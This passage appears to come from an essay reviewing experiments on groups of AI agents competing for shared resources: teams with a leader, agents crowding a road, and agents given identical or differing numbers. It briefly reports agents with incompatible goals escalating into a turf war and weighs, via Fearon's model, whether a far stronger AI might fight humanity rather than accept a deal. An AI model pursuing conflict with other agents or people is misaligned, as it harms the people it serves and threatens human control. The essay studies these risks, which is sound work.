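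Adding a leader with no jobs of its own helped teams of every size. When Paliskara and colleagues told the leader to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than a single agent serving everyone. This partly supports the view that institutions can prevent losses from competition. However, Paliskara and colleagues warn that different people's agents won't always have a leader when they meet, and they mention Anthropic research in which agents with incompatible goals escalated into a turf war.

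Similar agents can also get in each other's way by making the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs. Groups based on a model called Sol completed 6 jobs on average. The average fell to 5.12 when every agent in a group received the same number and rose to 7.25 when each received a different number. The different numbers seem to have helped because they gave otherwise identical agents a way to choose differently.

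In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. When they added a sentence warning that others might follow a tip about which road to take, most agents avoided the nearly empty road, and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. When 15 agents shared the roads with 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44.

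The roads were equally finite for everyone, but the agents crowded each other more than they crowded the people. In ecology, competitors tend to coexist when they limit their own kind more than they limit each other. But better agents would presumably learn to use the empty road, and the people would lose their advantage.

We can't learn much from these experiments about an AI far stronger than the ones tested. In Fearon's model, the result depends on the AI's chance of winning and on how much fighting would harm it. In the experiments, an agent that stops someone else's job risks at most a lower score, and it can do only what the designers allow. A much stronger AI might find options the designers didn't think of. Researchers also can't safely give an AI a real chance to defeat humanity to see whether it would prefer a deal.
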